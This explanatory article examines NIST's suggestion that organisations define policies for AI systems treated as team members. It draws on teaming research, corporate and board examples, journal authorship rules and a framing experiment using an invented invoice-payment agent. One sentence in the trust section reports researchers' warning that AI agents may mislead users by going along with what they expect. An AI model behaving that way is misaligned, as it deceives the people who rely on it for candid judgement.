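# AI systems as designated members of human teams: accountability, risk tolerance and documentation

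## The official guidance that describes AI systems as team members

Some organisations now name an AI system as a member of a team made up mostly of people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, addresses the practice in one sentence of an online handbook, the AI RMF Playbook. In entry Govern 3.2 of the Playbook's *Govern* chapter, NIST suggests that organisations write policies for configurations in which AI systems are "explicitly designated and treated as team members in primarily human teams", and that they define these configurations "in relation to organizational risk tolerances, and associated documentation". The entry does not explain what counts as designating, as treating or as primarily human, so readers have to work out most of the meaning from the surrounding documents and close reading.

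### NIST, the framework and the Playbook

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, produced its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) under a 2020 act of Congress, after several workshops and two public drafts. The framework is a general guide to managing the risks of AI for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses it, in any sector. Its core consists of four functions: govern (set up policies and accountability), map (understand the context and the risks), measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* divides each function into categories and subcategories, and each subcategory describes an outcome that an organisation can check itself against. An organisation meets Govern 3.2, for example, when it has policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities" for human-AI configurations and for the oversight of AI systems.

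Team members come up only in the Playbook, the companion in which NIST suggests actions for reaching each outcome, and not in the wording of Govern 3.2 itself. Both the framework and the Playbook are voluntary, and NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety". Readers may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. A company could therefore satisfy Govern 3.2 in full without following the suggestion about team members, and neither text creates a legal duty by itself.

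### Three terms and an example

NIST defines an AI system as a machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. Spam filters and chatbots both fit this definition. An AI agent is an AI system that can also take actions with tools in pursuit of a goal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines agents similarly: they receive information from an environment and "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal", typically using a generative model and software that gives it tools. (NSA and CISA are the US government's signals-intelligence and civilian cybersecurity agencies.) The three agencies write "SI agents" because US agencies now use "Super Intelligence" as their name for AI. The term also appears in the title of an older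 NIST web page, *Super intelligence* (2017), and in a framework for bank examiners from the OCC, a federal regulator (2026).

A human-AI configuration is the division of tasks, checks and decisions between people and AI systems. In an appendix to the 2023 framework, NIST describes configurations that range from "fully autonomous to fully manual". An AI system may decide alone, pass the decision to a human expert, or give a human decision maker an additional opinion.

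In an invented example, a company's accounts-payable team, the group that pays its suppliers, has six people and one AI agent. The agent matches 2,000 invoices a month against the company's orders and its records of what arrived, then approves and pays them. A simpler program that only flagged doubtful invoices and left everything else to a clerk would be an AI system but not an agent. If the agent misreads an invoice, it will make a wrong payment unless the company has arranged for someone to check first. Without that check, an error rate of one per cent would mean 20 wrong payments a month.

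### The sentence, word by word

An organisation designates an AI system as a team member. The finance director of the invoice company, for example, might put the agent on the team chart, give it a written role and tell the six people that it now belongs to the team. The word "explicitly" excludes habitual use, so a clerk who privately uses a chatbot to draft letters to suppliers has not added it to the team.

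Treatment is how people work with the system from day to day. They hand it tasks, wait for its results before starting their own, and count on it when they plan the week. NIST joins the two words with "and", so read literally, an arrangement needs both. That excludes an agent that appears on the chart but that nobody relies on, which is probably harmless. It also excludes an agent that all six people rely on as they would a colleague, though no manager ever decided they should. This case is more worrying, because nobody made the decision that would have prompted a policy or a record. The wider outcome in Govern 3.2 still applies to it, because that outcome concerns human-AI configurations generally, and a sensible company would write its policy to cover both cases.

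The phrase "primarily human" doesn't specify a ratio. A team of six people and one agent clearly qualifies, and one manager with a dozen agents clearly does not. Harder cases depend on what one counts. The invoice team is overwhelmingly human by headcount but not by volume of work, because the agent handles all 2,000 invoices. Headcount is the more natural reading of "human teams", but it lets a team count as primarily human even when software makes nearly all of its routine decisions.

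The 2023 framework defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". NIST's *Map*, another chapter of the Playbook, defines it similarly, as the level and type of risk an organisation will accept while it pursues its mission. Risk managers often call that broad willingness risk appetite, and keep risk tolerance for a specific limit on a specific activity, such as the most the company will accept in mistaken payments per quarter. Only the specific kind is much use for defining a team role, because a statement that the company is careful with money does not settle whether the agent may pay a large invoice from a new supplier without asking anyone. NIST supplies no limits of its own, though the Playbook includes a simple method for scoring risks by impact and likelihood. The phrase "in relation to" implies that the company first works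 out what losses it can bear, then fits the agent's authority to that. Since NIST expects tolerances to shift as systems, policies and norms change, the authority should be open to revision too.

"Associated documentation" is the vaguest part. It presumably means that the policies should come with written records of the arrangement. NIST's suggested questions for such records include whether the organisation has documented the appropriate level of human involvement in decisions.

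NIST puts the words about team members in brackets directly after "human-AI configurations", as if to define the term. That definition would be too narrow, because it would exclude any AI system that nobody has named a team member, while the 2023 framework applies the same term to everything from full automation to manual work. It is better to keep "human-AI configuration" for the broad sense and to call the narrower arrangement a "team-member configuration".

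In this entry, NIST is in effect asking organisations to define the arrangement if they have made AI systems team members or are about to. It does not recommend that companies do this or suggest that teams perform better when they have.

### Overseers and users

Govern 3.2 also distinguishes the people who oversee an AI system from the people who use it. An overseer monitors the system and has the power to intervene, while a user works with the system or its output. NIST wants organisations to define the difference, and suggests proficiency standards and risk-management training for people who operate AI systems and people who oversee them. On the invoice team, a clerk who asks the agent why a supplier has not been paid is a user, and someone who samples the week's payments and can suspend the agent is an overseer.

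Treating an AI agent as a team member makes it harder to keep oversight separate from use. The people who work with the agent all day know its behaviour best and seem the obvious choice to oversee it, but they are also its users, with work to finish and an interest in not slowing it down. In its appendix on human-AI interaction, NIST mentions the humans in "Human-AI team configurations" separately from the people who oversee the system's performance. It does not forbid one person to do both jobs, but it expects the organisation to know which one that person is doing at a given moment.

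All of these roles belong to people. The Playbook refers to "the various human roles and responsibilities", and one of the questions for the records is how "the accountable human(s)" will respond when the system's accuracy changes. So the AI system can be part of the team, but NIST assigns it no responsibilities.

The entry has eight suggested actions, and two of the others matter particularly for a mixed team. In one, NIST suggests that organisations set up a way to collect information about the risks and outcomes of their human-AI configurations, and keep it up to date. For the invoice team, a list of wrong payments would be a start, but it would reveal little about the configuration. The company would also want to know who was supposed to catch each error, whether that person checked, and how often people overrule the agent and why. In the 2023 framework, NIST similarly noted that data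 on how often and why people overrule an AI system may be worth collecting, and added that the degree to which people feel able, and have an incentive, to challenge such a system needed further study.

The other action is to have policies for managing "known difficulties" in human-AI configurations, in human-AI teaming and in the way people experience and interact with AI systems. The Playbook entry does not list these difficulties, but its references give some idea of them. They include a 2022 report on human-AI teaming from the US National Academies, Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 article on "moral crumple zones" (people who take the blame for failures of automated systems over which they had little control), and Ben Green's 2022 critique of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. The 2023 framework describes one difficulty. In some conditions, such as when people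 make judgements based on perception, the AI part of a human-AI pair can amplify human bias until the joint decision is more biased than either would have produced alone. NIST notes in the same passage that people and AI systems can also complement each other and perform better together if whoever organises the team accounts for such variation.

### A second meaning of "human-AI configuration"

NIST also uses the term in a different sense. In July 2024 it published a companion to the framework that covers generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. The companion, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is usually known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and the seventh is "Human-AI Configuration". This risk covers arrangements and interactions that can lead a person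 to anthropomorphise a system inappropriately (credit it with human qualities it lacks), rely on it too much, become emotionally entangled with it, or show automation bias, which is excessive deference to automated systems. It also covers algorithmic aversion, in which experts avoid a system that would have helped them.

NIST uses "human-AI configuration" in the Playbook for an arrangement, which may be good or bad, but in the Profile for a kind of risk. Even within the Profile, NIST uses the term both ways. Under Govern 3.2, it suggests acceptable-use policies for "human-AI configurations", such as those involving chatbots and decision-making tasks, and labels the same action with the risk "Human-AI Configuration". A line headed "human-AI configuration" in a company's risk register, its list of identified risks, might therefore be a description of how the invoice team divides its work or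 a warning that the clerks have stopped checking. Naming the particular risk, such as over-reliance on the agent's approvals, avoids this ambiguity.

The Playbook's guidance for organisations that treat software as a team member is in slight tension with the Profile, which lists inappropriate anthropomorphising as a risk. Treating software as a team member could well encourage it. People who hear every day that an agent is their colleague may come to assume that it would notice something odd about an invoice, as a colleague would. The two documents are still consistent, because NIST objects only to inappropriate anthropomorphising and does not promote the team-member arrangement. But a company that follows the Playbook's suggestion has reason to read the Profile's seventh risk as well.

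### Where the guidance stands in late 2026

Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is still current, but NIST is revising it. The agency's main page on the framework offers only that version for download, and NIST had published no revised draft by early December 2026. A concept note that it released on April 7, 2026 is for a separate profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. NIST will update the Playbook only after it revises the framework.

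Part of the revision is already known. According to NIST's *Executive Summary*, an online excerpt of the framework with a note on its status, the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Govern 3.2 concerns none of these subjects, but it belongs to Govern 3, a category whose heading covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. If NIST rewrites or drops that heading, Govern 3.2 could be renumbered even if its wording survives. A company that relies on Govern 3.2 in its policies would be wise to record the text and date as well as the number.

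## What makes an AI system a member of a team

NIST leaves "team member" undefined, but researchers who study how people work with machines have argued about the term for decades. Most start with a definition of a team that psychologists wrote for groups of people. They disagree about whether an AI system can meet that definition and whether the definition leaves out things people take for granted in human members.

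### The functional account

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by an expert committee mainly for military operations, defines a team as "an interdependent group of members, each with their own roles and responsibilities", who come together to address a particular goal. The committee holds that an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on a role and can work interdependently with the other members. Membership therefore depends on what the system does in the group, whether or not it has a mind. This account comes from research on human teams. A 2022 paper by O'Neill and colleagues, a common source for definitions of human-AI teaming, takes its idea of a team from earlier work that drew directly on psychology.

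Members are interdependent when each one's results depend on what the others do. An infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but the National Academies committee counts these as tools because they have no interdependent capabilities and share no understanding with the soldier. The committee also does not count soldiers as a team if they each report separately to an officer and receive separate orders. By the same reasoning, six clerks who handled their own suppliers and never needed one another's work would be a department rather than a team.

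The committee also requires some autonomy, and asks from whom and to do what. A person who acts only when ordered to has little autonomy for that action, while space hardware that puts itself into safe mode has a lot. The invoice agent has plenty of autonomy to match and pay invoices, but none to choose suppliers.

"Responsibilities" in this definition means assigned duties. The committee holds that people should be in charge of the team and that they are the ones legally and morally accountable for what they do. An AI system can therefore fill a role without being accountable for the results.

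A teammate is a fellow member of a team, and the committee denies that the word implies anything human. Its preferred comparison is with working animals. Rescuers worked with search dogs and drones after a condominium collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, and neither a dog nor a drone has to search as a person would to count as part of the team.

Carter-Browne, Paletz and colleagues (2021), in *There is No "AI" in Teams*, use a stricter definition. Their definition has six parts: a boundary between members and non-members, interdependent members, different roles, at least three members, interaction among them, and shared goals. At least two members must be human, and the AI system must communicate with more than one of them. These conditions exclude a personal assistant that serves a single employee and a swarm of robots with one operator. They also exclude a smart speaker that only responds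 to commands, and any system that lacks its own view of the team's goals. A member must be able to detect when an order conflicts with those goals and report the conflict to a person.

They limit their analysis to designated team members, which they describe in almost the same phrase NIST later used in the Playbook. If NIST took the phrase from them, it may have meant a narrower class of systems than its wording suggests. That class would exclude an agent that worked for only one of the six clerks, even if the company had put the agent on the team chart.

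### What good coordination takes

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) started from what people do when they coordinate well and identified four requirements, all more demanding than having a role and depending on others.

Participants enter what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together, to relax their own short-term goals for the sake of longer-term shared ones, and to give a signal before dropping out. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers that the car will no longer behave as they expect. At a minimum, an agent on the invoice team would put an invoice it can't match into a queue that a clerk sees, instead of leaving it unpaid without telling anyone.

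Team members must also be predictable to one another, since people can only plan their own work if they know roughly what the others will do. A clerk should be able to tell which invoices the agent will pay on its own, and the agent should be able to allow for delivery records that always arrive late at the end of the month. Klein and colleagues note the irony that a system that adapts more to its users may become harder for them to predict.

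A participant is directable if others can change what it does as conditions and priorities change. One way to make software directable is to set policies, which are explicit limits on what an agent may do that people can change without rewriting its code. For example, if a supplier reports that someone has been sending forged invoices in its name, the finance team should be able to stop payments to that supplier within minutes.

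Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that participants share. It erodes easily, and people work to repair it. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues watched, a brigade commander phoned a staff member to check that they had seen a change on the shared display, because the commander could not tell from the display itself. A clerk on the invoice team might agree by phone that a supplier will replace some damaged goods before the company pays. The agent will pay before the goods are replaced unless the clerk records this agreement somewhere the agent can read.

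In 2004 Klein and colleagues judged that no automation existing or on the horizon could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They expected that agents might one day join in as a young child or a novice does, with a literal-minded grasp of language. Part of that judgement is now out of date. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, describe agents that plan work in several steps, explain their outputs, review their own work and keep up long exchanges with users. But an agent can write excellent English and still lack the two basic properties that Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, said it needs to be a team player: people can see what it is doing and will do next, and they can redirect it.

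It is also unclear whether the four requirements are conditions of membership. A clerk who never reads messages and pays invoices in no clear order is a bad colleague, but still belongs to the accounts-payable team. The requirements seem better suited to telling a good team player from a poor one, and some researchers hold that a machine can be a team player without being a teammate.

### The argument for membership, and the definition it rests on

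The functionalists' case runs as follows.

1. A team is a group whose members depend on one another, have different roles and work toward a shared goal.
2. Nothing in that definition requires every member to be human.
3. Some AI systems take on a role, depend on others and have others depend on them, and act with some autonomy toward the team's goal.
4. Those AI systems are therefore members of the team.

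Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first three steps. The third step, which describes how the invoice agent behaves, is hard to deny, at least if "toward the team's goal" only means that the agent's work serves the goal. The dispute is mostly about the definition. Carter-Browne and colleagues observe that researchers studying human teams did not list certain abilities that all people have, such as agency and the ability to plan. A definition that distinguishes human teams from other groups well enough may therefore be too broad when applied to machines.

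A lever is a simple counterexample. When McCarthy (2023), in *Tools or Teammates?*, put the question to other human-factors researchers in an online forum, Christopher Miller replied that a lever is a machine, is independent of its user, and works with the user toward a common goal in a different role. Yet Miller wouldn't call a lever a teammate. Miller doesn't oppose the idea of machine teammates, and thinks they differ from levers in complexity and independence of action. Requiring autonomy excludes the lever, but it makes membership a matter of degree, and nobody has proposed a threshold.

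In *'Human-AI Teaming'*, a review of the National Academies report, Quandt (2023) offers a case that is harder because it involves a person. Someone sits at a station and does as instructed, unaware of the goal or of working with anybody else. The person has a role and contributes to the goal, but Quandt denies that they are part of a team because there is no shared intention. On this view, a shared intention requires each member to be aware of its own task, aware that the others are aware of theirs, aware that the others are aware of this awareness, and so on without end.

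Taken literally, the endless series would probably disqualify most human teams too. In a note, Quandt weakens it to each member assuming that the others are handling their tasks in a similarly rational way. The example of the person at the station still holds under this weaker version. A functionalist can answer the example by requiring more than a contribution, but this concedes that having a role and being useful is not enough. Carter-Browne and colleagues, for example, also require a view of the team's goals that the system can share.

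### Intentions and trust

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass made the best-known case against machine teammates in 2007. They held that teaming is an inherently human activity, in which animals and machines may assist but cannot be members, and concluded that "robots fail as teammates." However, in an earlier experiment with 56 participants, *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) found that people who were told they were interdependent with a computer came to treat it as a teammate. These positions are compatible because people can regard something as a teammate even if it cannot do what a teammate must.

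Groom, in *What's the Best Role for a Robot?* (2008), says that successful teammates must share a goal and mental models (working pictures of the task and of one another), put the group's needs above their own, see their dependence on one another as a good thing, know and fulfil their roles, and trust each other. Groom thought all of this depended on the ability to hold a conversation, which no robot then came close to having. Conversation is no longer the obstacle, but the requirements about needs and trust remain difficult. A clerk who stays late to finish a payment run gives up an evening, and the others know it. An AI agent has no evening to give up, so it is hard to see what putting the group first could mean for it.

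Carter-Browne and colleagues reply that if a teammate is human by definition, the argument against AI members is circular. They then discuss trust, which has an emotional side (concern and personal ties) and a cognitive side (expectations about competence and reliability). They grant that AI systems lack the emotional side, but a system can track how reliable each colleague's work is and estimate how the next task will go. It can also be vulnerable in a sense, because it may need inputs from others that it cannot constantly monitor. For instance, the invoice agent cannot match anything correctly if a clerk has entered the wrong delivery.

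The point about tracking reliability is convincing, but the point about vulnerability is less so. Groom and Nass required that a loss of trust affect both parties. When a clerk's mistake leads the agent to make a wrong payment, the company loses money and the clerk may lose sleep, but it isn't clear that the agent loses anything. Functionalists can say that a team needs dependable behaviour, not a member who can be hurt. That is reasonable for paying invoices, but less reasonable where people keep their commitments partly because they would mind letting the others down.

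Lou and colleagues, who favour treating agents as active members, also say that AI agents may be more compliant than people in a conflict and may mislead users by going along with what they expect. A clerk who asks whether an odd-looking invoice is fine would want a colleague who is willing to say no.

### The objection that the metaphor hides human control

In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the 2021 book *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" mainly because of its effect on design. Shneiderman prefers "tele-bot" for a device under human control and "supertool" for technology that greatly extends what people can do. On this view, the Da Vinci surgical robot is a tele-bot that a surgeon guides from a console, and NASA's Mars rovers are advanced automation with dozens of operators. Calling such machines teammates obscures who controls them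 and who is accountable for the result. For the same reason, Shneiderman approves of the US Air Force's change from "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" vehicles.

The metaphor also encourages designers to build systems that imitate people. One team built a rescue robot that sent its operators text messages describing what its camera picked up, when the video would have given them more information faster. Shneiderman says, however, that users should feel fine about calling their computers teammates.

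The National Academies committee thought these arguments had merit but kept the metaphor. It answered that who controls whom is a separate matter from who is on the team, and that teammates need not be equal in authority or ability, since a human team can have a boss. The committee wants AI systems to do what they do best, such as fast computation, and people to do the rest, so good team design does not require AI systems to imitate people. It added that the need for coordination grows as technology becomes more capable, which makes research on teams more useful.

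The committee's answer succeeds as a point about concepts. But Shneiderman's worry is partly about what people come to believe when they hear the word, and settling that takes evidence about how colleagues respond to the label, not a definition. "Tele-bot" fits the invoice agent poorly, because people set its limits and look at some of the results, but nobody steers it through 2,000 invoices a month. *Can AI Make the Team?*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who would rather treat AI as a powerful tool whose input people consider carefully. That suits a system that gives advice, but the invoice agent usually pays invoices before anyone has considered them.

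Bruni and co-authors, who build AI systems of this kind, call the debate between "tool" and "teammate" "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick" instead. The choice of word may well matter less than the properties people argue about when they choose one.

### Five kinds of team under one name

Researchers have run many experiments on "human-AI teams", and the teams differ a great deal. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) searched three databases for that phrase in papers from before April 2025. They narrowed 552 results to 53 papers, which contain 54 studies, and classified each team with a scheme that psychologists devised for groups of people.

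Hughes and Habli grouped teams by four characteristics: interdependence, roles, leadership and communication. Interdependence is sequential when one member must act before another can, reciprocal when two members go back and forth, and intensive when all members work together at once. Roles are functional if members do different jobs and could not swap, and divisional if any member could do any part. Leadership may rest with one designated member or be distributed among several. Communication either follows a chain of rank or runs freely among everyone, in a star. Hughes and Habli also recorded each team's life span and physical distribution, but did not use them for grouping because they were hard to apply to AI systems. Software has no obvious location, and many papers gave no indication of how long the team was meant to last. "Ad hoc" in two of the group names below therefore describes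 most teams in those groups but is not a requirement.

| Type | Studies | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One person, one AI system | Sequential | Functional | Designated | Chain |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more | Intensive | Functional | Distributed | Star |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person, one AI system | Reciprocal | Functional | Designated | Chain |
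| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI system | Reciprocal | Divisional | Distributed | Star |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more | Intensive | Divisional | Distributed | Star |

In a typical AI-assistant study, a model suggests a label for a picture and a person makes the final choice, though the person could do the whole job alone. An ad hoc dependency team has specialists who need one another throughout, such as an AI navigator with a human pilot and a human photographer on a reconnaissance mission. Forced dependency involves only two members, neither of whom can finish alone. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, for example, each player has access to only some of the steps. Hughes and Habli use "equanimity" for teams whose members all do the same job. For example, a person and an AI system might both try to score in the car-football game *Rocket League*, or three or four people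 and an AI system might each answer a quiz question and then agree on a joint answer.

The remaining 12 studies had rarer combinations of characteristics, and eight of these studies had a combination that no other study shared. Across the whole sample, AI systems advised others in 32 studies and managed others in two, while people managed others in 20 and advised others in four.

Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over from one type of team to another. The AI-assistant and paired-equanimity teams both consist of one person and one AI system, but they differ on all four characteristics in the table. An insight into how two *Rocket League* players share the lead is of little use to someone who reads a model's suggestion and then decides alone. Reviews that average over all "human-AI teams" can hide such differences. Hughes and Habli base their doubt on how the teams are structured,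 and they did not test whether any particular finding transfers. One of them also did all the coding, and some of the categories had to be reinterpreted to fit AI systems. Still, anyone who applies a result from one kind of team to a very different one seems to bear the burden of showing that it transfers.

The invoice team resembles the AI-assistant type in its sequential work, separate roles and designated leader, but it has seven members, and its AI member takes actions, whereas the assistants only advise. The teams of three or more in the table all work intensively together, unlike the invoice team. The study closest in headcount had six to eight people and one AI system, but the people were doing management coursework and the AI system answered prompts.

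Researchers in the sample also apply their own definitions loosely. Many require that members have unique, complementary abilities and that the AI system be more than a tool. Hughes and Habli calculate that applying these requirements strictly would exclude 25 of the 54 studies (46 per cent). It would exclude all 18 AI-assistant studies because the system is hard to distinguish from a tool, and the seven equanimity studies because the members are interchangeable.

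### Four cases

None of these definitions comes with rulings on everyday systems, so the verdicts here are applications of their wording.

| Case | Functional account | Six-part definition | Requirements for good coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Probably not a member | Not a member | Mostly unmet |
| Autopilot | Member | Probably not a member | Partly met |
| Credit-scoring model that a clerk reads | Depends on the meaning of interdependence | Not a member | Mostly unmet |
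| Invoice agent | Member | Member, if it can report conflicts with the team's goals | Depends on the set-up |

Whether a spam filter counts as a team member depends on what counts as interdependence. The filter does its job without asking anyone. It looks like a tool because its user relies on it much as a soldier relies on a helmet, with almost nothing to coordinate. But if sequential work is enough for interdependence, the filter qualifies as a team member, because it has to act before the user reads the mail. Hughes and Habli warn that a generous reader could find interdependence in a calculator or an automatic light.

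The credit-scoring model raises the same problem in a more realistic setting. It produces a score, which a clerk uses to decide on the loan. The clerk depends on the model but not the reverse, so on a strict reading they are not interdependent. Carter-Browne and colleagues would exclude the model anyway, because it deals with only one person. Yet the most common type of "team" in the experiments has the same structure. In one experiment, people estimated house prices, saw a model's prediction and then adjusted it, which is nearly what the clerk does.

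An autopilot qualifies as a team member under the functional account because it has a clear role, flies with considerable autonomy, and both depends on the pilots and is depended on by them. It probably fails the six-part definition, even with two pilots aboard, because a conventional autopilot holds a course and an altitude without representing the purpose of the flight. Its record on coordination is mixed. Pilots can redirect it, but Klein and colleagues describe cockpit automation that left crews wondering what it was doing and what it would do next. When ice builds up on a wing, the automation can compensate without alerting the crew until it nears its limit, and the pilots then take over late and unprepared.

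The invoice agent does best because it has its own role, works from orders and delivery records that people enter, and deals with all six members of the team. Whether it also meets the stricter requirements depends less on the underlying model than on how the company has connected it to the rest of the team. The agent lacks common ground with the team if it has no queue for doubtful invoices, and it isn't directable if clerks can't put a payment on hold. The company could add both features in an afternoon, but a careless software update could remove them without any change to the team chart.

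## What changes when an organisation names an AI system a team member

Whether to call an AI agent a team member and whether to give it a teammate's work are separate decisions. The invoice agent would match and pay the same 2,000 invoices a month with or without the title. If the title matters, it does so by changing how closely the six people who work with the agent check its payments and whom they consider responsible for a wrong one.

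Organisations designate an AI system through several different acts, and some of these change much more than others.

| Act | What it changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A human name | How colleagues talk about the system | Everything about its work |
| Its own account | What data and tools it can reach; logs can separate its actions from those of people | Whether anyone reads the logs |
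| A place on the organisation chart | Colleagues can see where its work fits | Whether anyone checks that work |
| A human manager | One person has the job of supervising it | Whether that person has the time and power to stop it |
| A job description | Its tasks, if the software enforces the description | What happens when it meets a case outside them |
| A vote | The system's output can settle a decision | Who answers for the decision |

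*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the combination with an invented accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger. The agent has a job title, a place on the finance team's workflow chart and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders and can schedule a routine invoice for the next payment run, but a human manager has to sign off before any money leaves. The company could delete the name and the reviews and keep the same control over payments. An agent with the power to pay would be more dangerous, even if it had no name and no place on the chart.

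### Digital workers, digital employees and AI directors

Lattice, a company that sells human-resources software, made the most literal attempt to designate AI systems as team members. On July 9, 2024, its chief executive announced in *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way in Responsible Employment of AI* (Franklin, 2024) that "digital workers" would get official employee records. Customers would be able to onboard and train them, set their goals and performance metrics, and give them systems access and a manager. A screenshot showed a sales agent called Piper listed as an employee on an organisation chart.

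Lattice dropped the plan after three days. On July 12 it added a note to the announcement saying that it "will not further pursue digital workers in the product". HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains ‘big misunderstanding’ over AI rollout* (2024) described this as a pause, but the note's wording is more definite. Criticism of the plan had been nearly universal. Raconteur's *Lattice CEO on ‘digital worker’ misunderstanding* quotes a vice-president at Xelix, which makes AI software for invoices: "I can't decide if this is just ridiculous and stupid or seriously dangerous."

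Some of the anger was about things Lattice had not proposed. The headline of *A $3 billion software unicorn scrapped its plan* (Rogelberg, 2024), a report for Fortune, referred to giving AI workers "rights", but the announcement contained none. Even without Lattice's plan, a security team would want a record of which agents a company runs, who manages each one and what each can reach. People seem to have objected to keeping that record in the same form and place as their colleagues' records.

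Wiles and colleagues note that the US bank BNY reports having "digital employees" on its payments team, the kind of vocabulary that Lattice dropped. In mid-2025 BNY told the Wall Street Journal that it had dozens of them, with their own logins and human managers, and that some checked payment instructions, a job close to the invoice agent's. Apart from the title, much of this is ordinary access control. A separate login lets the bank see which actions the software took and cut off its access without locking out a person.

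By January 2026, some organisations were listing AI agents on their organisation or work charts. Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23 per cent said that their organisation did this, while 31 per cent said that their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate. The researchers recruited through a professional expert network, and a fifth of the managers worked in firms of more than 10,000 people, so these figures are not estimates for companies in general. Among managers whose organisations had AI agents on the chart, 76 per cent said that the organisation presented AI as a tool and 51 per cent said that it presented AI as a teammate, so at least a quarter reported both descriptions.

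Two state-linked investors have given AI systems roles on their boards. In early 2024 International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, made an AI system called Aiden Insight a board observer, which could analyse data and advise the directors but not vote. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, went further in October 2025, when it announced that a system called SKAI would join its board as a voting member. Whether or not company law recognises such a vote, the practical difference between the two roles is large. An observer's bad advice does harm only if a director accepts it, whereas a voting member could decide the outcome itself when the other directors are evenly split. Shareholders can ask a human director to explain a deciding vote and can remove the director if the explanation is poor. They could also remove SKAI, but removal would not penalise it as it would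 a person.

### Why journals refuse to name AI systems as authors

Scholarly journals faced the same choice in early 2023, after a handful of papers had listed ChatGPT as an author, and they rejected AI authorship. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors, said that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the submitted work. It added that they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements because they are not legal entities. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, gave a similar reason, that a chatbot cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality.

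Under the ICMJE's general test for authorship, an author must have contributed substantially to the work, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of the work. A current model could do much of what the first two conditions require. It fails the last, however good its contribution, because nobody can hold it to an agreement. The journals thus separate function from designation. They let authors use AI systems and ask them to disclose the use, but they list only people as authors.

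A company might answer that a team chart differs from a byline. Readers take the names on a paper as the people who vouch for it, whereas a chart mostly shows colleagues who does what, and a junior clerk can appear on it without being accountable for much. The distinction is fair as long as people read the chart that way, and researchers can test whether they do.

### Experiments that change only the description

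The most relevant experiment comes from the team that surveyed the managers, Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues at the research institute of the consulting firm BCG. Managers received five documents with built-in errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Finance managers got budget documents and human-resources managers got job descriptions. The researchers randomly told managers that they themselves had used an AI tool to produce the drafts, that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, or that a human employee called Alex had. The documents were identical across the three conditions. Of the 1,261 managers in the survey, 857 came back for the experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check. The public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), dates the experiment to January 9–16, 2026, so the draft paper's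 "2025" looks like a mistake.

The main measure of review quality was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that were real errors) with recall (the share of real errors that the manager caught). It runs from 0 to 1, and a manager can't raise it much by flagging everything. Managers could also ask for a second reviewer. Nearly everyone did when this was free, so the researchers relied on a version in which managers who asked gained money if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost money otherwise. Each manager also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, their leadership and the AI system.

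Across all 813 managers, describing the AI as an employee rather than a tool made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart. The table gives the change from the AI-tool description to the AI-employee description.

| Outcome | AI agents not on the chart | AI agents on the chart | Average with the tool description, AI agents on the chart |
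|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | +0.02 | −0.07 | 0.44 |
| Asked for a second review, at a possible cost | −3 points | +22 points | 50% |
| Accountability assigned to self | +1 point | −9 points | 51 |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | +2 points | +8 points | 19 |

In relative terms, review quality fell by 16 per cent and requests for a second review rose by 44 per cent. Wiles and colleagues attribute this to a change in how managers see their job. In their account, managers who use AI as a tool see themselves as checking their own work, whereas those with an AI employee see themselves as supervising another worker and tend to blame that worker for mistakes. One manager they interviewed had an agent named Kevin, and people in that workplace asked "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something went wrong, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

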